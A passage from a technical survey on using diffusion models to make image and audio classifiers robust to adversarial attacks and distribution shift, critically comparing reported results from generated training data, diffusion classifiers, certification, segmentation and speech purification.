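With 1 million generated images, this raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.35% to 64.09%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Huang and colleagues measured the effects of generated images and feature alignment separately for ConvNeXt-B. Adding 4 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and aligning the features raised it further to 56.42%. Clean accuracy also improved at each step, from 71.91% to 74.40% and then 76.30%.

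They also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would provide equally useful features. They trained the same architecture to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, and used its features as the alignment target. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.62%, which is lower than with no alignment. This is fairly direct evidence that the denoising objective itself produces useful features, although the gain from the denoiser's features on CIFAR-10 was less than a percentage point.

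### Generated images for ordinary accuracy and shifted data

Generated images have been less reliable for ordinary training. Sastry and colleagues report that Azizi and colleagues improved ImageNet classification by adding images from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, but that the improvement depended on suitable prompts and sampling settings. Sastry and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ravuri and Vinyals in which even a small share of lower-quality generated images noticeably reduced accuracy.

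Newer text-to-image models do not necessarily produce better training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a separate ResNet-50 on images from each of 13 generators and tested it on real photographs. Training on ImageNet gave 73.0% accuracy. The best generator was the old Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 45.5%, while the newer Flux-dev gave 19.3% and Qwen 9.9%.

The classifier trained on Qwen's images labelled 97.9% of new Qwen images correctly, so it had learned its training data well. The paper concludes that generated classes are easier to tell apart than real ones. A classifier trained only on images of typical, well-lit dogs is poorly prepared for the variety of real photographs, and probably even worse prepared for fog or cartoons.

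On CIFAR-10, generated images can replace the real ones entirely. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer adversarially, once on real images alone and once on generated images alone. Training on generated images gave 94.4% clean accuracy and 73.6% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 77.2% and 56.9% for real images. The generator had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, so its images closely resembled the test data. A text-to-image model, by contrast, draws from a much broader distribution and receives only a prompt.

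Researchers have tried several ways to bring generated images closer to the target data. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that generated images can worsen generalisation if used indiscriminately, and lists fine-tuning the generator, conditioning it on real images and improving the prompts as the usual responses. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) gives the generator an altered real training image along with the text prompt. The real image keeps the result close to the target data and the alteration adds variety, which makes the generated images more useful for training without changing the generator.

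Training on generated images that closely match the original data may have limited benefit for shifted images, since a generator that faithfully reproduces clean photographs is unlikely to produce fog or embroidery. DiffAug partly avoids this problem because it deliberately degrades its images, but it made little difference on renditions.

### Do the gains come from extra data?

Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on datasets much larger than ImageNet. When classifiers improve by training on images from these models, the gain might therefore come from the extra data used to train the generator and not from anything specific to diffusion models.

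The objection is strong for ordinary accuracy. Sastry and colleagues report that Bansal and Grover found no advantage in images from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. A more direct test replaces generated images with relevant real photographs retrieved from the generator's own training set. Geng, Krishna and Koh, also cited by Sastry and colleagues, concluded in 2024 that real images still perform better. If so, generating images is a less effective way to use existing data than retrieving real ones. A large training set also does not guarantee useful images, as the poor results of the newest text-to-image models show.

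Generated images can improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10 even when the generator has seen only the original 50,000 training images. Gowal and colleagues found that images from such a generator were about as useful as extra real photographs. Wang and colleagues also used a generator trained only on the original images, and their best classifier's robust accuracy was about 4 points higher than that of the best RobustBench entry that uses extra photographs. The generator can't add new facts about the world, but it has learned to produce plausible images that fall between its training images. These help a classifier prone to robust overfitting, though an ordinary classifier may gain little from them.

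Extra data can still make a large difference. Wang and colleagues compared two generators on TinyImageNet, a smaller data set drawn from ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 for a WideResNet-28-10.

| Generator's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| TinyImageNet only | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| All of ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

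About four fifths of the total gain in robust accuracy appeared only when the generator was trained on the larger data set. The two runs mixed real and generated images in different proportions, which may account for some of the difference. A generator trained only on a new data set may therefore not improve robustness as much as it did on CIFAR-10.

### The cost of using the prior only in training

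A classifier trained adversarially or with DiffAug runs at its normal speed, whereas DiffPure needs about 100 denoiser calls per CIFAR-10 image. A classifier without random steps is also easier to evaluate.

The extra computation happens during training instead. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that generating attacks in ten steps makes each iteration take nine times as much computation as ordinary training. DiffAug needs much less because it calls the denoiser once per training image. It is slower than augmentations such as AugMix but fast enough to run during training. Generated images can also be reused. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained on the sets that Wang and colleagues had released.

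An adversarially trained classifier, unlike a purifier, remains tied to one threat model, even when most of its training images are generated. Huang and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28-10 trained against ℓ∞ attacks with 20 million generated images. It kept 70.25% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A network of the same design that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks, with 50 million images, kept 83.63% under almost the same limit.

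## Classifying with the diffusion model itself

In the methods so far, a separate classifier picks the label, and the diffusion model only changes that classifier's inputs or training data. A diffusion model can also do part or all of the classification. One approach trains a small classifier on a frozen denoiser's features. The other uses no separate classifier. It gives a class-conditional diffusion model each label in turn and picks the label with which the model predicts the noise most accurately.

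### A small classifier on frozen features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) classified images using denoisers trained without labels. They added noise to each image up to a fixed level t, ran the denoiser once and took the output of one of its internal blocks. They averaged this output over positions in the image into a single list of numbers, then trained a small "head", either one linear layer or one attention layer, to predict the class from that list. The denoiser's weights stayed fixed, so training took little compute.

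On ImageNet, a linear head at t = 90 had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. The corresponding figures for an attention head at t = 150 were 74.3% and 39.0%. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, all with features from the same block. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
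|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, t = 10 | 81% | 81.3% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 4% |
| Linear head, t = 30 | 77% | 77.4% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Attention head, t = 50 | 81% | 81.0% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 46% |
| Attention head, t = 90 | 73% | 73.8% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 97.9% | 52.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are inconsistent. AutoAttack runs several attacks, including APGD, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD. Yet for both attention heads it is about 12 points higher. The linear head at t = 30 keeps 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 5% under AutoAttack, so the PGD attack must have missed most of the perturbations that work.

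Randomness probably explains much of this. The program adds fresh noise each time it classifies an image, and AutoAttack's results are unreliable for random defences, as they were for DiffPure. The linear heads in the table use little noise and the attention heads use more, so the apparent robustness under AutoAttack may come from the noise level rather than the type of head. The clean and AutoAttack figures for these heads are all whole numbers, so they probably come from samples of about 100 images, with a standard error of up to 5 points.

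The ten-step attack hardly lowered the accuracy of any head on CIFAR-10. If the ImageNet attack used similar settings, the 46.3% is weak evidence of robustness. Yagoda and colleagues also don't state the size limits of their attacks, so their results are hard to compare with those of other defences.

Huang and colleagues re-tested the attention head at t = 50. When the attack averaged its gradients over noise draws, robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also trained a linear head on features from a different diffusion model and held the noise fixed during the attack. This classifier resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but it was not competitive with adversarially trained classifiers.

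Training the denoiser's weights as well made a larger difference. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a denoiser's feature extractor with a classification head on CIFAR-10, and it reached 87.8% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy. An ordinary network trained adversarially on the same data reached 84.6% and 55.3%. So starting from the denoiser helped mainly with clean accuracy, and most of the robustness came from the adversarial training.

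Yagoda and colleagues also used frozen features to detect objects in photographs. At t = 60, a detector's score fell from 59.2 to between 36.5 and 43.6 under three attacks. At t = 120, their table lists the same four scores for two detectors, which looks like a copying error.

### Choosing the label with the smallest error

The second approach starts from Bayes' rule. If p(x | y) is the probability of image x among images of class y, then

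p(y | x) = p(x | y)·p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k)·p(k)

A diffusion model can't compute p(x | y) exactly, but it gives a lower bound on its logarithm. The derivation has three steps:

1. The forward process can turn x into many different noisy chains x_1, …, x_T. The probability p(x | y) equals an average over these chains of a ratio: the probability that the model's reverse process produces the chain and x, divided by the probability that the forward process produces the chain from x.
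2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms inside the average therefore gives a lower bound, and it turns the product over steps into a sum.
3. Each term in the sum compares the model's reverse step with the exact reverse step, which has a formula because x is known. Both are bell curves of the same width, so the term depends only on the distance between their centres. That distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise.

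The result is

log p(x | y) ≥ C − L_y, where L_y = Σ_t w_t · E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² ]

The weights w_t come from the noise schedule, and C is nearly the same for every class. If all classes are equally common, putting the bound into Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−L_y) / Σ_k exp(−L_k)

The most probable label is therefore the one with the smallest weighted error. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) derive this formula by assuming that the gap between the bound and the true value is close to zero. The formula also holds if the gap is the same for every class, because the gap then cancels out.

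### A two-class example

Suppose again that each image is a single number. Cats follow a bell curve centred on −1 and dogs follow one centred on +1, both with variance 0.25. The input, x = 0.2, is 0.8 from the centre of the dog curve and 1.2 from the centre of the cat curve.

We now add noise of variance 0.25, which is about t = 145 on DDPM's schedule. For an ideal denoiser, the expected squared error in the predicted noise is 0.25 + d², where d is the distance from x to the centre of the class named by the label. The error is 0.89 with the label "dog" and 1.69 with "cat", so the classifier chooses "dog".

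If the steps are very small, summing the errors over all noise levels with the weights from the bound gives L_cat − L_dog = 1.6. The probability of "dog" is then 1/(1 + e^−1.6), or 83%. Applying Bayes' rule directly to the two bell curves gives the same answer.

These are averages over the noise, and a single draw can favour the wrong label. At the noise level above, "cat" has the smaller error whenever ε exceeds 0.4, which happens in 34% of draws. A diffusion classifier therefore needs many denoiser calls per label, spread over noise levels, noise draws or both.

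### How well diffusion classifiers resist attacks

Chen and colleagues built such a classifier from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. On its own, the classifier kept 35.9% accuracy at 8/255. They then added a stage that moves the input towards more probable images before classification. The program does this in five steps. In each step, it picks a random noise level, computes how to change the image to reduce the error the denoiser makes without a label, and changes the image in that direction. It limits the total change to 8/255 per pixel value. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

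The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images. StAdv is the attack that moves pixels slightly. The times are per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

| System | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞, with generated images | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% | 9.76 |
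| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 1.43 |

RDC's main advantage is that it did well against all three attacks without training on any of them. But StAdv did not lower the accuracy of the plain diffusion classifier at all, which may mean the attack was badly suited to it. Earlier classifiers built from generative models did much worse. Two had 0% accuracy at 8/255 and a third had 8.2%, so modelling the images of each class does not guarantee robustness.

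Chen and colleagues also calculate that an optimal diffusion classifier would have 100% robust accuracy. However, their optimal model has the smallest possible error on the test images as well as the training images, so it has memorised the test images and their labels. An attacked image is still much closer to its original than to any image of another class, so this model can classify it correctly by comparing it with the memorised images. The calculation is therefore little evidence of how robust a classifier would be on new images.

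To save time, Chen and colleagues changed the last layer of the denoiser so that one call predicts the noise for all ten classes. When they trained this network with the ordinary classification loss, it reached 82.5% accuracy on test images but had no robustness. For RDC, they instead trained it to copy the noise predictions of an ordinary class-conditional denoiser. The classification-trained network's lack of robustness is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a network trained to classify noisy images was a worse source of features than a denoiser.

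The evidence for RDC's 75.7% is weaker than for the plain classifier's 35.9%. An attacker can compute exact gradients for the plain classifier, but computing them through all five of RDC's preliminary steps takes too much memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which here treats those steps as if they left the image unchanged. They could check this approximation only on a version with one preliminary step, where exact gradients gave 69.5% and BPDA 69.9%. Those results are close, but the approximation may get worse over five steps.

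The diffusion classifier's robustness seems to depend less on randomness than DiffPure's does. Its gradients for different noise draws had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, and averaging over up to ten draws made no difference in a test on 64 images. A less random version of RDC, which averages over all noise levels at each preliminary step, still had 73.2% robust accuracy. The preliminary steps alone are not a reliable defence, since the same averaging cut robust accuracy from 71.7% to 2.3% when they were paired with an ordinary classifier.

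Other groups soon re-tested DiffPure, but no comparable independent re-test of RDC seems to have appeared. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* also reports results on CIFAR-100 and on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, RDC reached 80.5% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for adversarial training. On 256 ImageNet images at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 58.4%, less than 2 points above the best adversarially trained classifier. That difference is too small to mean much with so few images.

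*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) applies the approach to photographs of faces and reports that a modified training method makes the classifier much more accurate under attack. One of its three attacks, Square, works by trial and error and made only 50 tries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack's standard version.

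### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

The same team looked for a guarantee that better attacks could not overturn. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) first prove a limit on how fast the classifier's probabilities can change as the input changes. The errors that decide the label are averages over Gaussian noise. A small change in the input shifts the distribution of noisy images only slightly, and the denoiser's outputs are bounded, so the averages can't change abruptly even if those outputs do.

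Let K be the limit on the change in any class probability per unit of ℓ2 distance. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation shorter than

R = (p_A − p_B) / 2K

can change the label. This radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156 on CIFAR-10. It is small because the proof assumes that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate all the way along the perturbation.

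To certify larger radii, Chen and colleagues combined the classifier with randomised smoothing, so it has to label noisy copies of the input. For each copy, the classifier calls the denoiser once without a label to estimate the clean image. It then adds more noise, makes new estimates with each label, and picks the label whose estimates are closest to the first. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the one-step results of Carlini and colleagues.

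| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step, then a classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The diffusion classifier did better at every radius, although it used a tenth as many noisy copies and no images from outside CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.0, it was still behind the fine-tuned classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues, which reached 46.6%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64, the diffusion classifier certified 38.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 32.8% at 1.0. The best of the other methods in that comparison certified 31.5% and 18.6%.

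With ten classes, 1,000 noise levels and 10,000 copies, classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 100 million denoiser calls. Chen and colleagues found two ways to reduce this. Using the same noise for every class makes the comparison fairer, so eight noise levels are enough for accurate labels. For ImageNet, a quick first pass rules out most classes. They estimate that these measures cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

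### Shortcuts and shifted data

A classifier trained to separate cows from camels may learn to recognise grass and sand. This *shortcut* works on the training data but fails on a cow in the desert. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that a class-conditional generative model is less likely to depend on shortcuts because it has to model the whole image, including the cow.

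They trained diffusion classifiers and ResNets from scratch on four image benchmarks and compared them. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a person is blond, and few blond men are in the training set. Camelyon has microscope images from several hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The shifted score is accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst-performing group for the others.

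| Benchmark | Ordinary training, original data | Ordinary training, shifted | Best method against shortcuts, shifted | Diffusion classifier, original data | Diffusion classifier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

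The diffusion classifier had the highest accuracy under distribution shift on all four datasets, though it beat the best rival on CelebA by only half a percentage point. No method received information about which shortcuts to avoid. The diffusion models had 395 million weights and the smallest ResNets had 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better. A more important limitation is that the classifiers were trained from scratch, which engineers now rarely do. Starting from a network trained on a large image collection might close part of the gap.

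Li and colleagues looked for the cause on a fifth benchmark, a set of online comments, using a language model instead of a diffusion model. Once an ordinary classifier could label most comments correctly with a shortcut, its training signal from them almost disappeared, while the generative model kept learning from all comments. Training a network both to predict text and to classify it did not help. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for classification alone and 61.4% for the generative classifier. In that test, modelling the data helped only when the model's probabilities also decided the label.

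Generative classifiers do not always outperform non-generative ones. Li and colleagues made artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. A simple generative classifier ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, a standard non-generative method, needed thousands. But when the reliable feature was four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both the original and shifted data.

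Li and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which diffusion classifiers trained only on ImageNet did better on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. They also cite Jaini, Clark and Geirhos's finding that large pretrained generative models rely more on shape than on texture, as people do. This *shape bias* should help with drawings, but these models had also seen far more data than ordinary classifiers. Huang and colleagues cite the same study as showing that training a classifier on noisy images increased its shape bias but lowered its accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Shape bias alone is therefore not good evidence of generalisation.

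Fog is also a problem for this approach. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model's likelihood bound separated clean CIFAR-10 images from blurred or noisy ones, but not from images with fog or frost. This fits the earlier DDA results, in which the denoiser left fog in place.

### Labelling every pixel

Segmentation assigns a class to each pixel, so it needs features that record where things are. Earlier methods took these features from a frozen text-to-image model, but Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model as a Generalist Segmentation Learner*, describe the resulting maps as noisy, coarse and inconsistent between layers. Their system, DiGSeg, fine-tunes only some of Stable Diffusion's attention layers. It learns to remove noise from a picture of the correct segmentation, given the photograph and the name of a class. They found this worked better than using the diffusion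 model only to extract features.

The usual score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. After training on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, DiGSeg scored 43.2 on a test set with 150 classes. ODISE, which extracts features from Stable Diffusion, scored 28.7, and the best system without a diffusion model scored 41.8.

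Results in new settings are less impressive. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the COCO-trained DiGSeg scored 38.5 and the best rival scored 37.9. In a separate test, training on ADE20K, another general collection, raised the Cityscapes score to 43.6, but training on both collections gave only 39.0. The choice of training data therefore affected the score more than the choice between DiGSeg and its closest rival.

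Wang and colleagues also report results on satellite, farming and medical images. These seem to come from versions trained on each kind of image, so the results show that the design can be adapted, but not that it generalises without retraining. For roads in satellite images, DiGSeg scored 65.8, compared with 57.3 for the next-best general-purpose system and 68.8 for a specialised one. It did less well on medical images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a text encoder that handles medical terms poorly.

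A similar approach has been used for depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. Wang and colleagues describe Marigold, which fine-tunes a pretrained denoiser on large depth data sets. Neither system is a frozen component that tasks can share, because each task needs its own fine-tuned weights.

### Accuracy and speed compared with ordinary classifiers

On ImageNet, classifiers trained on frozen features have lower clean and robust accuracy than adversarially trained models. Huang and colleagues' best adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B was 2 points more accurate than Yagoda and colleagues' attention head on clean images. It was 17 points more accurate under attack, even though it was tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the ten-step PGD attack used on the attention head. Training on frozen features takes much less compute, which may matter to someone who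 doesn't have enough for adversarial training.

RDC is more competitive on CIFAR-10. In 2026, Huang and colleagues trained a vision transformer that reached 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. RDC's robust accuracy is almost 4 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 5 points lower and the attack used to test it was only approximate. RDC also takes over 100 times as long per image as the adversarially trained network in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

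The amount of computation rises further with the number of classes. An ordinary diffusion classifier needs a separate set of denoiser calls for each label, so 1,000 ImageNet classes take 100 times as many calls as ten CIFAR-10 classes. Using fewer noise levels only partly solves this, since Chen and colleagues found that it clearly reduced robustness while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. Li and colleagues call the computation that generative classifiers currently require "impractically high".

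DiGSeg is faster because a single denoising step is nearly as accurate as many. It processes 11 images per second when it makes one single-step prediction per image. Averaging eight two-step predictions raises its score on COCO from 48.2 to 50.8 but cuts the speed to three images per second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is still slower than segmentation systems that do not use diffusion.

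## Speech and other audio

A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so the same diffusion formulas apply to it. Researchers have used audio diffusion models to clean attacked recordings before classification and, in mostly separate work, to remove background noise from speech.

### How sound differs from images

A *waveform* records air pressure at regular intervals, typically 16,000 times per second for speech. Many systems convert it into a *spectrogram*, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is in each short stretch of time. An image model can process this grid like a picture, but the grid's two axes mean different things. Moving a dog up in a photograph doesn't change what it is, but moving a sound up in frequency can change the vowel, and the order of sounds in time determines the word. The grid also usually leaves out *phase*, the position of each frequency within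 its cycle, which a program needs to turn a spectrogram back into sound.

Recordings also vary in length, while image diffusion models take inputs of a fixed size, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They add that earlier defences were designed to exploit the dependence between neighbouring sounds but remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

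Listeners may not hear an audio perturbation if a louder sound masks it. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, use a model of hearing to estimate how large a change would go unheard at each frequency and moment. The same change may be inaudible under a vowel and obvious in a pause, so a single limit for the whole waveform is only a rough guide to audibility. Many papers also report a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 30 decibels the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's energy, and at 0 decibels the two have equal energy.

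### AudioPure step by step

AudioPure, the method of Wu, Wang and colleagues (not the group that trained the large vision transformer), adapts DiffPure to short spoken commands. The program does the following:

1. It noises the waveform to step 3 of a 200-step schedule.
2. It runs three random reverse steps with DiffWave, a public diffusion model for waveforms.
3. It converts the result into a spectrogram whose frequency bands are spaced roughly as the ear perceives them.
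4. It gives the spectrogram to a ResNeXt network, a type of image classifier, which assigns the label.

DiffWave's β_t rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, so the noise at step 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.024 on a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, which is 12 times the main attack's limit of 0.002. The noise still does not hide the attack. A perturbation at that limit throughout a one-second recording would have an L2 norm of 0.25, and the earlier formula for a single image then gives a divergence of about 53, more than for the CIFAR-10 attacks at t = 100. As with images, the denoiser has to remove much of the perturbation.

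Ho and colleagues had found two formulas for the reverse noise σ_t² about equally good for images, but Wu and colleagues found that the larger one, β_t, left audio noisy and lowered accuracy. The formulas differ most near the end of the reverse chain, where β_t can be three times as large as the alternative.

The main tests used SC09, a set of recordings of the ten spoken digits. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD attacks by an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The last column shows accuracy under FAKEBOB, an attack that queries the system repeatedly instead of computing gradients.

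| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.002 | ℓ2, 0.253 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Average smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure, waveform | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| AudioPure, spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% | not given |

The spectrogram version used an image diffusion model trained on spectrograms of the same recordings. Wu and colleagues suggest it did worse because a spectrogram contains less information than the waveform. All the figures are whole numbers, so the test set may have had only about 100 recordings. If so, differences of a few points mean little.

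The diffusion model also did much better than an ordinary denoiser. Wu and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a speech-separation network, to remove adversarial perturbations. Under a 70-step attack, accuracy with Conv-TasNet was 1%, or 41% after further training on attacks against the whole system. Accuracy with AudioPure, which uses the diffusion model, was 84% without any training on attacks.

More reverse steps helped only against larger perturbations. Under a ten-step attack with a perturbation limit of 0.002, accuracy fell from 94% with one reverse step to 67% with ten reverse steps. When the limit was 0.016, accuracy was 0% with one reverse step and 69% with five.

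On a second dataset, with four keywords of varying length, AudioPure had 91% accuracy on clean audio and 61% under a ten-step attack. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned DiffWave on those keywords, so this result does not show that the same weights work on both datasets.

### Certified results for spoken digits

Wu and colleagues also certified AudioPure's robustness using one-step denoising and 100,000 noisy copies of each recording. The table compares AudioPure with a classifier trained on noisy recordings, both at σ = 0.5.

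| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| AudioPure with one denoising step | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |

The certificates are more informative here than for images because a radius of 0.25 covers almost exactly the perturbations used in the attacks. This includes the ℓ∞ attacks, since a change of 0.002 in each of 16,000 numbers has length 0.253. The guaranteed accuracy at a radius of 0.25 is 40%, compared with 84% measured under attack, although the certified system uses far more noise.

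Less noise might narrow the difference. Wu and colleagues tested only σ values of 0.5 and 1.0, but a σ of 0.1 would make the noisy copies much easier to recognise and still allow radii up to 0.38.

### Speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person by computing a similarity score and comparing it with a threshold. The usual measure of its performance is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. Random guessing gives 50%, and an attack can push the rate above that.

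*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) trained a denoiser called DAP on attacked recordings of celebrities. Without a defence, a PGD attack raised the equal error rate from 0.8% to 91.7%. DAP cut it to 3.3% after 1,000 training iterations but only to 7.1% after 80,000. The longer training reduced the error on unattacked recordings from 2.5% to 1.3%, so the denoiser may have learned to preserve its input more faithfully, including the changes made by the attack.

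Adding Gaussian noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.01, gave 3.7% on attacked recordings and 2.3% on unattacked ones. DAP's clearer advantage was sound quality. Five listeners heard no difference from the original in 52% of the purified samples and noticed significant noise in 12%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, also with Bai as first author, examined the same question using attacks that do account for the purifier. The table shows equal error rates under a 50-step attack. The last row is the paper's own method, which trains a network on attacked recordings to predict helpful noise and uses no denoiser.

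| Defence | Unattacked | Attack on the verifier alone | Attack on verifier and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | 69.35% |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | not given |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

The noise-only defence is the same as AudioPure's first stage, because one step of DiffWave's schedule adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The paper concludes that noising provides most of the robustness. The third column supports this, but the last column doesn't, because the error rate under an adaptive attack is four times as high without the denoiser. This is closer to the image results, where the reverse chain provided most of the lasting protection. But the learned noise did about as well as AudioPure, so a diffusion denoiser isn't the only way to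 resist this attack. The paper doesn't mention averaging the attack over noise draws, which could raise all of these error rates.

### Speech recognition

For whole sentences, stopping an attack is easier than recovering what the speaker said. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) altered 900 recordings so that DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, would transcribe them as phrases such as "open all doors". The attacks produced the exact target phrase in 71% to 94% of cases, depending on sentence length. Purification with DiffWave reduced this rate to at most 1.3% with one step and to zero with two.

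The transcripts were still poor. For medium-length sentences, two steps raised character accuracy on attacked recordings from 20.6% to 39.7%, but lowered it on clean ones from 86.0% to 67.3%. The public DiffWave model was probably trained only on spoken digits, which could explain some of the damage to full sentences. The attack targeted only the recogniser, so the zero success rate is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

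A stronger recogniser seems to cope better with the distortion. The speaker verification tests also measured word error rates with Whisper, a recogniser that the attack did not target. On clean audiobook recordings, one step of AudioPure lowered the word error rate from 3.9% to 3.2%. On attacked celebrity recordings, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.6% with AudioPure and to 8.5% with noise alone, so the denoiser did not make these words easier to recognise.

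Purification can also remove some of what makes a speaker's voice recognisable. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) concerns systems that imitate a voice from a short sample. Purifying the sample cut the success of two attacks from nearly 100% to 0.39% and 2.34%. But unattacked samples quickly came to sound less like the speaker as the number of diffusion steps increased.

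### Detecting fake speech

A deepfake detector depends on faint traces left by speech synthesis, and a denoiser trained only on real speech might remove them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) therefore uses an image diffusion model fine-tuned on spectrograms of both real and fake speech. The program first purifies a recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. If the score changes a lot, the program purifies the original recording again with much more noise. Otherwise it leaves the recording unchanged.

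The table shows equal error rates for two detectors under an ℓ∞ attack. "Aware" means the attack takes the defence into account. Quantisation rounds the numbers in the waveform to coarser values.

| Defence | AASIST, unaware | AASIST, aware | RawGAT-ST, unaware | RawGAT-ST, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Quantisation | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Same purification for every input | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
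| Purification only when flagged | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

Quantisation, which needs no neural network, beat both diffusion purifiers on AASIST. The selective purifier also lost nearly all of its advantage when the attacker knew about it. It flagged over 90% of the earlier attacked recordings, but only about a third of those designed to keep the score from changing.

The aware attack is fairly weak because it uses 20 steps, 8 noise draws per step and approximate BPDA gradients. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might do more damage. The purifier copies phase directly from the attacked recording, so any part of the perturbation in the phase survives. It is also slow, taking 6 to 9 seconds per recording for the light pass and 24 to 45 seconds for the heavy one.

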